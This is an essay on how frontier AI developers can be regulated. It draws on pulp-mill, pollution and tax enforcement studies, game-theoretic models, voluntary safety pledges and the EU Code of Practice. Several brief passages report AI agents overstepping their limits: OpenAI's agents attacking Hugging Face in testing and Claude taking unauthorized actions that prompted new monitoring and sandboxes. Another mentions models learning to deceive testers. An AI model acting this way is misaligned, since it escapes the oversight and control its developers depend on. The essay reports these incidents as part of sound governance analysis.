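Many mill managers said they needed a "social licence", meaning they could operate only as long as the community accepted the mill. The nine American and Canadian mills with comparable records discharged, on average, less than 40% of the amount of the main water pollutants that their permits allowed. This was partly a safety margin against accidental violations and partly, the managers said, for the neighbours.

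Neighbours got companies to deal with problems that the law had left out. The clearest case is smell, which mattered a great deal to people who lived nearby but little to regulators, who concentrated on measurable harm to health and wildlife. One mill spent $13 million on an odour control system that no law required. A mill in Georgia decided not to fight its neighbours over the colour of its waste water, which its permit did not mention, and other mills spent money on hiding harmless steam.

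The best evidence is a comparison of two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and close to several environmental groups, and had an exemplary record. The other was the main employer in a remote company town and did much worse, although it belonged to a larger, richer company. With only two mills, something other than their settings could explain the gap, but it can't be a difference in the law and probably isn't a lack of money.

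Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, added pollution data, which support Coglianese's point that the largest gains came from regulation. The worst mills had also moved closer to the best. Regulation could not explain the remaining differences, which varied with local pressure and management style. The researchers graded management style in five types, from "Environmental Laggards" to "True Believers", before they analysed each mill's pollution figures. But the sample was small and partly chosen by reputation, and the researchers could not measure how strong the social pressure on each mill was.

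Regulation also strengthened pressure from neighbours. New Zealand gave residents the right to object when a mill wanted to change its permit, and one mill received 169 submissions. A Canadian province published a scorecard of environmental performance, and managers there feared the publicity more than they feared the agency. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so the public has less information it can use to put pressure on developers.

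The social licence had limits for pulp mills, and most of them apply to AI. Nobody outside a developer can tell that a model has become better at deceiving its testers, whereas a mill's neighbours can smell sulphur. Customers boycotted chlorine-bleached paper partly because dioxin, a toxic by-product, turned up in nappies and coffee filters. They were less likely to act on harm that stayed at the factory. Similarly, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, people who used ChatGPT that week had no reason to notice. But developers have famous brands to protect, unlike pulp mills, so a scandal that reaches the product could hurt them more.

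The paper company Champion spent $330 million on one mill in North Carolina and cut the mill's chlorinated pollution far below the limit that regulators eventually set. Pulp prices then fell, and Champion, left with higher capital costs than its competitors, sold the mill in 1999. An AI developer that pays for precautions well ahead of the law takes a similar financial risk.

### Why the older evidence may not fit

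Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the industries in the older studies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten in the United States. With so few companies, a regulator can assign experts to each one, and rivals can watch one another more easily. But each company is also harder to replace, so a threat to shut one down is less believable.

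The standards are also unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to identify and measure frontier AI risks, and they show how quickly even a simple threshold goes out of date. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold that California later wrote into SB 53. Developers may also have an incentive to keep a model just below such a threshold, which would comply with the law but could add to the danger.

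Most of the knowledge relevant to enforcing safety rules is private. A tax office can check a return against what employers and banks report, but nobody outside a developer keeps a comparable record of its training runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see inside AI companies. Publishing measurements helps, but the company still chooses what to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that governments have little technical expertise of their own.

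Governments are also customers. A state that relies on a developer for its defence or public services has more ways to put pressure on the company, but it also has more reasons not to. Its position is similar to that of the mill's neighbours in the company town, who were gentler with the mill because they depended on it for work.

Developers can also afford to fight rules in court. One Australian mill manager said that his company had been to court three or four times over bad smells, had pleaded guilty each time and had argued only about the size of the fine. xAI sued before the rule it opposed had taken effect. In December 2025 it took California's Attorney General to federal court to block a law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law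 an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training data are valuable because they are not public. SB 53 is less vulnerable to that argument, since a safety plan reveals less than a list of training data. But any regulator that asks a developer for sensitive technical evidence should expect a similar suit and draft its demands accordingly.

### Four kinds of developer

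Large listed companies have the most to lose from a scandal. Investors can sue them for misleading statements about safety, and their size makes them easy for regulators and journalists to watch. They also have the biggest spending commitments and the best lawyers. They can explain a delay to shareholders much more easily if it also applies to their rivals than if they chose it alone.

A start-up has less reputation to protect and may run out of money before a careful release pays off. If it has few assets, a large damages award deters it little more than a moderate one, since either would bankrupt it. SB 53 fines only large developers, so it puts the least pressure on the companies with the most reason to take risks. Investors and large customers who care about safety could make it a condition of investing or buying.

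Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. They give up the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model, and people who misuse a copy may never deal with the developer. Customers' trust and the fear of a recall therefore do little to restrain these developers, and a regulator has to get its precautions in place before publication. Open-weight models also complicate the assurance problem. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier, and a company that expects this will worry that its restraint just lets someone else catch up.

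Foreign developers fall under these laws only where they do business. The European Union can threaten to close a large market to them, but that hardly matters to a company that doesn't sell there. For American companies, China is the main reason to doubt that restraint at home is enough. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. His plan for slowing down instead includes coordination with China, which he acknowledges would be hard to verify. American regulators can assure OpenAI that Anthropic is following the rules too, but they have no comparable way to reassure either company about a developer in China.

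## The enforcement pyramid

Officials and scholars have long disagreed about whether companies obey the law only out of fear or will usually fix a problem once someone explains it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that both happen, and that the useful question is when to punish and when to persuade. Under their approach, called responsive regulation, the regulator starts with persuasion, escalates only if the firm does not respond, and eases off when it reforms.

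They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, which is widest because most cases should end there. In their example, which might suit pollution control or workplace safety, a firm that ignores persuasion gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution. After that, the regulator suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. Other industries would need other steps.

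### Why start gently and keep a big stick

The argument for the enforcement pyramid starts from the observation that people who run firms have mixed motives. Braithwaite, a criminologist, interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Some nursing homes agreed to expensive changes even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Others gave residents a miserable minimum of care and kept the money they saved as profit, yet two of these continued to look after people who could no longer pay. The same manager could be conscientious one month and greedy the next, so an inspector who sorted managers into good and bad in advance would often be wrong.

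A responsive regulator therefore needs to know only whether a company complied, not what its motives were. With frontier models, compliance is often hard to determine.

Starting with punishment can turn a willing firm into a hostile one. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer called Smith who has made an honest mistake. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, Smith stops trying to understand the law and tries to win. If the auditor assumes a misunderstanding, he apologises and pays. In experiments on children and students, strong rewards and punishments secured obedience at the time but weakened participants' willingness to behave well afterwards. A company's legal staff may take less offence than an individual would, but whole industries do organise against regulators they resent and share tactics for fighting them.

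Punishment is also slow and expensive. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. And where technology changes faster than detailed rules can be written, as it does in AI, regulators have to rely on persuasion because they have few such rules to enforce.

Persuasion alone fails because a firm focused on profit will take advantage of a regulator that always assumes good faith, and honest firms will resent paying for precautions that their rivals skip. So the regulator needs a severe sanction in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the more severe this sanction is, the more often persuasion will be enough.

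However, a regulator whose only sanction is very severe is also weak, because nobody believes it would, for example, take a television station off the air over a minor offence. It needs intermediate steps that it could plausibly use. On this view, California is badly placed even to persuade developers, because it lacks both the intermediate steps and a severe last resort.

In 1992, there was little evidence that regulators with severe powers can get firms to comply while rarely using those powers. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had found a group that had huge powers but almost never used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks but preferred to talk to them informally. The study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. Its finding is consistent with the theory, but also with the possibility that the regulators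 were too close to the industry to act.

The last premise is that regulators should forgive firms that reform, because a firm that is still treated harshly after reforming has gained nothing by it. Ayres and Braithwaite add that treating a reformed firm as responsible makes the firm more likely to stay responsible.

They also proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. At its base, an industry regulates itself. The next step is "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state steps in if the firm fails to enforce them. The two steps above that are detailed government rules, first with discretion over punishment and then without it. SB 53 closely resembles enforced self-regulation without the approval. If developers keep writing frameworks that are easy to meet, the theory implies that lawmakers should move up a step,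 and that prospect gives the more careful companies a reason to pressure the others.

### The enforcement game

The political scientist John Scholz reached the same policy in 1984 by assuming that firms care only about money. He treated enforcement as a repeated game. A lenient regulator overlooks technical breaches as long as the firm serves the purpose of the rule, and a harsh one enforces every detail. The table shows invented payoffs for the firm in one round.

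| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

The firm gets zero when it spends money on a better way to cut pollution and the regulator insists on the standard equipment as well. In a single round, the firm does better by evading whatever the regulator does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The regulator is similarly tempted to be harsh. Both therefore end up in the bottom right corner, although both would prefer the top left.

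Repetition can change this. Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means that it is lenient in the first round and afterwards copies the firm's previous move. Let *d* be the value of each round to the firm as a fraction of the one before. Because the regulator remembers only the last round, the firm has three courses to compare:

- Always comply: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- Always evade: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)
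- Alternate between evading and complying: 5 + 0 + 5*d*² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − *d*²)

Complying is at least as good for the firm as permanent evasion if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, so *d* must be at least one half. It is at least as good as alternating between evasion and compliance if 3(1 + *d*) ≥ 5, so *d* must be at least two-thirds. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains compliance only if the firm values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. A firm that cheats, is punished, is forgiven and cheats again is harder to control than one that always evades. Compared with complying throughout, it gains 2 points each time it cheats and loses 3 in the next round.

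The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers. In Scholz's own example, the firm pays $1 million if it exploits a lenient regulator, $2 million under mutual cooperation, $3 million under mutual hostility and $4 million if it complies under a harsh regulator. With those costs, *d* needs to be only one half.

*d* is the firm's patience multiplied by the chance that there will be another round. A developer that values next year's profits at 95% of this year's, but sees only a 70% chance that the race will still be open, has a *d* of 0.665, just below the two-thirds required. If the regulator learns of each evasion a round late, the required *d* rises to about 0.82, because *d*² must then reach two-thirds.

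Suppose a developer expects one release to decide the race. Later rounds then matter less to it, and evading on that release pays more. Either change can be enough to make it stop complying. If evading pays *x* instead of 5, the developer gains *x* − 3 now and loses at most 3 later, because tit-for-tat punishes for only one round. Once *x* is above 6, even a perfectly patient developer will evade. If evading pays 10, the regulator would have to stay harsh for at least three rounds to deter it. Even at the original payoffs, a patient developer that knows which release is the last would comply until then and evade on that one. That is the worst time for it to evade, since the last release would presumably be the most capable model.

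Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a purely profit-seeking firm will cheat every time in a one-off encounter, and that some offences are too lucrative for any threat to deter. For those offences, they propose stopping the firm from acting instead of threatening it.

Developers' conduct suggests that they do not see themselves as playing a single decisive round, or at least not yet. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within months of one another, and Anthropic's spending commitments make sense only for a company that expects to sell models for years. But the belief that matters is the one a company holds when it decides on a particular release, and a developer that thought its next model could take over most of its research might see that release as decisive.

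Cooperation develops best when the same few people deal with one another repeatedly, but so does capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry. Australian agencies that dealt with fewer firms, or with a single industry, were less likely to prosecute, which Ayres and Braithwaite admit could reflect either cooperation or capture. Regulators of frontier AI will have the same problem because there are so few developers. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a public interest group that sees everything the regulator sees, sits in on negotiations and can sue if the regulator will not. The Midas Project already does some of this work, but SB 53 gives it none of these powers.

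### Harrington's two groups

Firms often comply even when inspectors seldom visit and fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation that doesn't assume firms feel a duty to comply. In his model the regulator puts firms into two groups. Those with a good record rarely see an inspector and face only small fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a strict group, with more inspections and bigger fines, and can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

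Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this on 114 Purdue University students, who played for money. Students in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Each student chose 61 times whether to comply, as the cost of compliance and the chance of returning to the lenient group changed.

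A firm in the strict group that would have to pay 200 a round to comply faces an expected fine of only 150, so violating is cheaper in any one round. But violating also keeps the firm in the strict group. If costs in each round count 0.9 times as much as those in the round before, violating forever costs 1,500. If a clean inspection gives the firm a 90% chance of release, complying until it gets out and cheating whenever it is in the lenient group costs about 877. Economists call the extra incentive to comply created by the chance of release "leverage". If that chance is only 10%, the same plan costs about 1,737, and the firm does better to violate every round.

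Some forgiveness therefore helps, but it is easy to forgive too readily, which produces a serial offender like the one in Scholz's game. Under the 90% rule, this firm would still be in violation about 69% of the time, because it cheats whenever it is in good standing. For a firm whose compliance cost is 100, lowering the chance of release from 90% to 10% would reduce the time in violation from 69% to 20%.

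The students' choices shifted in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than the theory predicts. With a compliance cost of 200, everyone in the strict group was predicted to violate when release was unlikely and nobody when it was likely. The actual violation rates were 49% and 37%. In the lenient group, where the theory predicts violations, the rates were 86% and 89%. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gap to ordinary error, with people usually picking the more profitable option and making fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more.

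The students played against fixed odds for about $13, with no inspectors or lawyers involved, so they may not have behaved as companies would. Still, the idea could be useful where the law caps fines, as it does in all three states. Because there are so few developers, an AI regulator does not need to ration inspections, but it could vary the burden on each company. For example, it could require outside tests before each release from a company that had broken its framework.

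### Escalation in practice

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a system much like Harrington's to enforce the Clean Air Act. A plant with serious or repeated violations becomes a "high priority violator" and stays one until it has fixed every outstanding problem. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene and other chemicals in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have been open. The refinery became a high priority violator. The next year, it received double the usual fine for a small release of a kind that had happened there before. It then made two investments in pollution control and lost its high priority status in 2013.

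Their data cover 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013.

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter | Chance of an investment in pollution control in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

The raw figures cannot show that escalation works, since the worst plants would attract more inspections and bigger fines under almost any system. So the economists modelled how plants weigh the cost of new equipment against the consequences of remaining in violation. In the model, high priority status alone was as bad for a plant as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because it damaged the plant's reputation with its neighbours. In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) also simulate a system without escalation. They estimate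 that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, or that the EPA would have to impose 519% more in fines to hold the damage steady.

These effects are large, and they are the best available evidence that a graduated system achieves more than a flat one for the same money. But no real plant operated under the flat system. The model also assumes that plants care only about cost, so the result supports the upper part of the pyramid but provides no evidence about goodwill. Escalating the fines even faster would have gained little. The harm is of a kind that allows a second chance, because a plant that leaks can pay, install new equipment and go back to normal.

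Christian's *Why Evasion Under a National Sales Tax Would Explode the Tax Gap* describes a Florida pilot scheme that tested a gentle first step more closely, on businesses suspected of keeping sales tax they had collected for the state. Officials first sent the business a letter setting out the evidence against it. The business could explain itself or agree to correct the problem. If it did neither, it could face a full audit or a criminal investigation. In one exercise in a single county, 192 dealers had kept $21.4 million, more than a third of the tax they had collected, and officials had not selected any of them for audit.

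*Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (Christian, 2017) compared businesses that got the responsive approach with groups that faced deterrence alone. The responsive approach produced $322.19 in tax assessments for every dollar it cost, while deterrence alone produced $5.21. The responsive approach's indirect effect, presumably on businesses that heard about the campaign, was more than twice its direct effect.

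Politeness probably doesn't explain a sixtyfold difference. The assignment was not random, and investigators had searched outside data for likely thieves before they wrote to anyone, so much of the gain may come from knowing whom to write to. The outcome measured was also tax assessed, which is little evidence of whether the businesses stayed honest. The scheme does show that a polite letter can bring in a lot of money when it contains proof and prosecution may follow.

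The most direct test of tit-for-tat, and the most discouraging, comes from Australia. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how a regulator had reacted to them during an investigation, and how they had reacted to the regulator. The answers probably come from a postal survey about Australia's competition and consumer regulator that 999 large businesses returned in 2004 and 2005. Parker and Nielsen describe that survey in *The Fels Effect*.

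Nielsen and Parker found little sign that regulators were using tit-for-tat. Where regulators did use it, there was a small amount of evidence that it improved behaviour and none that it improved attitudes. They also tested a version of responsive regulation based on restorative justice, and found clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. These results are a problem for the theory, which predicts improvements in both. However, the survey recorded what managers thought the regulator was doing, and they may well have remembered a measured response as an aggressive one.

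Tit-for-tat may be rare partly because it is hard to do. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, a review of the research, warns that inspectors without training or guidance use their discretion inconsistently, which can look like favouritism and leaves firms unsure what the rules are. Firms also tend to see regulators as harsher than the regulators intend. Citing Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk's study of the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority, the review also warns of a "vicious circle of antagonism", in which tough treatment makes a sceptical firm more sceptical, which leads to tougher treatment.

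An AI regulator could avoid some of this. A single team can handle a handful of developers and keep its decisions consistent, and the companies have lawyers who can tell when a regulator is only giving a warning. The antagonism is harder to avoid. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) argues that the strategy is likely to succeed only where the regulator can keep the law in line with the moral views of the people it regulates. A company like xAI, which called California's training data law unconstitutional, would see each step up the pyramid as further proof that the regulator is in the wrong.

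The British legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected more broadly in 2008 that a firm's conduct may depend more on competition or its industry's culture than on anything the regulator does. If so, tailoring the regulator's response to each of the firm's actions will achieve little. Frontier AI is an obvious candidate for this problem because developers are under pressure to release early.

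Regulatory Frontlines counted 24 cases in which scholars had measured how responsive regulation performed. It did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials applied it and what else was changing. Four of the eight successes were not quantified. The review predicts that the approach will do better where the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly and the firm takes a long view, which is what Scholz's game would suggest.

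### When one failure is too many

Scholz argued for tit-for-tat partly because a regulator using it loses only once to a firm that always evades. One loss may be acceptable when regulating a factory, but not if it involves a model that helps someone start an epidemic, or a set of weights that anyone can copy and nobody can recall.

Baldwin and Black, too, objected that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels when the risk is catastrophic. Braithwaite replies that a regulator should normally start at the base by talking, even in serious cases, but that a grave enough danger overrides this presumption.

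The reply is sound, but the exception is hard to limit when applied to AI. Lawmakers regulate frontier models because they fear catastrophe, so a nervous official could invoke the exception every time and never start at the base of the pyramid. It would help to judge each breach by the harm it could cause. A late report leaves the regulator less well informed, and a phone call is the right response. Publishing the weights of a model that has failed a test for weapons risk could do permanent harm within hours. Many cases fall between the two, as the release of GPT-5.3-Codex did, because nobody can say how dangerous the breach is.

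In such cases the regulator could stop a firm without punishing it, by ordering a short hold on a release. The regulator would not be accusing anyone, and officials and engineers could keep talking during the hold. If the tests found no problem, the company would lose some weeks of sales. Those weeks matter in a race, so a regulator could not order holds casually. It would also have to know about the problem before the release, but SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its report on a new model until the model comes out.

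## Persuasion and voluntary commitments

Persuasion means giving a firm reasons, knowledge or recognition without threatening it. An official persuades by explaining a vague duty, lending the firm an expert or giving it an award. An official who adds that noncompliance will bring a fine is issuing a warning. Sometimes a regulator offers a firm lighter treatment under the law in return for its agreement, and the firm knows that refusing will bring more scrutiny. This is negotiation backed by law, so a promise made on those terms is weak evidence of what persuasion alone can achieve.

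Persuasion should work on a firm that wants to comply but does not know how. It should also work where a rule is unclear, since both sides gain from settling its meaning before anyone breaks it, and where compliance is so small a burden that a good reason is enough. Frontier developers meet these conditions when they publish a safety framework, which demands little of them, but not when they have to hold back a model. A developer that hesitates to hold back a model has usually already heard the arguments, so repeating them is unlikely to change its decision.

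### Pledges under the Clean Air Act

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when American industrial facilities kept their promises to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

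Surveillance and threats are easy to confuse because the same agency usually supplies both. Ruvinsky, in an article on the study, credits regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". A plausible explanation is that a firm that pledges under threat has what it wanted once the threat recedes, while a firm that pledges freely has its own motive. Regular inspections then help the managers who care, who can point to the next visit when colleagues question the spending. Watching competitors helps with the assurance problem, because a firm risks less by keeping its word if inspectors would catch a rival that broke the same promise.

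Nobody assigned inspectors or threats to these facilities at random, so firms that pledged freely may already have been better run. Every facility also faced possible fines, so the study cannot show that pledges work without penalties. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records and absent among those with worse ones. Rewarding firms with less scrutiny is risky if scrutiny is what makes them keep their word, but the facilities with clean records still improved.

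An AI regulator cannot yet sort developers this way, because their legal records go back less than a year and the main entries are disputed. Short told Ruvinsky that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs", but the Midas Project sees little beyond what developers publish.

### Advice, awards and tax agreements

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) offers smaller businesses free, confidential advice from consultants who issue no fines. The service is voluntary, but an employer that accepts must correct any serious hazard the consultants find, or OSHA can send an inspector. OSHA also recognises workplaces with good safety management and low injury rates through its Voluntary Protection Programs. It exempts members from routine inspections but still investigates serious accidents and complaints at their sites.

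Low injury rates among members are poor evidence that recognition works, because a workplace needs a low rate to join. Suppose half the plants in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers, the other half have six, and only the safer plants join. Members will then have a third of the injury rate of non-members, even if the scheme has changed nothing.

Comparing each plant with its own past removes only part of the problem. Some plants qualify for recognition after a few lucky years, and their injury rates would tend to rise after they join, which makes recognition look less useful than it is. A firm that calls in a consultant after a bad accident would probably have had a better year next anyway, so the advice looks more useful than it is.

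Tax authorities have made similar offers to large companies, which resemble frontier developers more closely than a small workshop does. The Netherlands began "horizontal monitoring" in 2005. A company keeps internal controls meant to catch its errors and tells officials about doubtful tax positions as they arise. In return, it gets quick answers and lighter auditing. The US Internal Revenue Service started its Compliance Assurance Process the same year. Officials review a large company's major transactions during the year and try to settle disagreements before it files its return.

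Companies join mainly for certainty, which is valuable where the law is unclear and the sums are large. But a company with an aggressive tax scheme has little reason to show it to officials early, so members may have few disputes only because the companies most likely to have them stayed out. Members also know that both authorities can still audit them.

An AI regulator could adopt the practice of talking with companies early, and settle questions like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model goes on sale. This would place little burden on a company that wants to comply.

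### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

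Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since a company has good reason not to reveal its defences to thieves. There are also no scores from before the commitments, so the results cannot show what the commitments changed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects which companies signed first, as when safer plants join a programme first. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first disagreed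 on about a quarter of them, largely because the commitments were vague.

Companies later made more specific promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies initially agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept these promises. The number of signatories later grew to 20, and eight of those had still published no framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

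A 40% failure rate is poor for a promise that was so easy to keep. Still, twelve companies did publish what they had promised, most of them before any law required it.

The safety frameworks that developers published were thin. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. At least one developer had therefore already found each of those practices feasible, but the rest had not followed its example. Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry.

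The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on their overall safety practices, not only on these promises. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as dangers grew.

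Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own controls. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The companies' retreat from pledges to pause matters more than the grades, and anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of their policies.

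### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has explained its retreat in the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds, each with stricter safeguards. The company would pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The policy seems to have had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which were part of the stricter safeguards it activated in May 2025. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, but the filters are a real precaution and no law required them.

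In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had described the highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

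That last remark describes the assurance problem from a developer's point of view. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe a further justification that should worry anyone who relies on thresholds. If reaching a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive to decide that its model has not reached it. Persuasion does not remove that incentive, but an outside tester could if the company did not control the result.

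The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards. Some of the stronger ones, including protection of model weights against theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and may give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation. They are still fairly sympathetic, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

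The promise was also weaker than many people thought. From its second version, the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not correct the impression that the commitment was binding. The text has kept changing. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

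Anthropic then paused some of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs agents. OpenAI had already committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter for the decision to pause. The letter, which both companies had endorsed, called for government help in building a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. It may have made a pause easier to announce. But both companies had just had agents act outside their control, and fixing the sandbox before continuing is ordinary prudence. The old policy had promised to stop before a failure, which is much harder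 without a rule that also stops competitors.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models.

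Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and lists xAI separately because it signed only the safety chapter. Khayat notes that Meta publicly refused to sign on July 18, 2025. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position.

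A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code's measures, and the European Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow them. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That period ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine and began sending formal requests.

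Signing is therefore mostly a choice about how to prove compliance, and because companies that don't sign may face extra scrutiny, it is a form of negotiation backed by law. The Code uses persuasion where it should work best, by telling willing companies what a vague statute means in practice. Rewarding signatories with less paperwork is reasonable as long as the Commission still checks their safety work closely. If it checks that work less often because a company has signed, it gives up the surveillance that seems to have made pledges work under the Clean Air Act.

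Whether a company signed the Code is also a poor guide to its conduct. In the institute's index, Meta, which refused to sign, ranked higher than both Mistral, which signed the whole Code, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Mistral has not published a safety framework, but it may have submitted one privately, since the Code requires signatories to give theirs to the AI Office.

### Which promises need an inspector

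Developers will often keep a promise without supervision if keeping it helps them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about security flaws, attacks and dangerous capabilities. Each has a reason to take part, since an attack on one company may soon hit the others. The forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared. A regulator could probably get developers to exchange testing methods in the same way, because better tests are easy to share and developers want to find faults before release.

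Protecting model weights and delaying a release both cost a developer a great deal, and outsiders may not find out that it has cut corners until something goes wrong. A regulator that relies on promises to do either needs to check the security arrangements and test results itself, at every developer, so that careful developers know their rivals face the same checks. These inspections can begin without an accusation or a threat, but they need legal authority because the developer with the most to hide is the least likely to agree to them.

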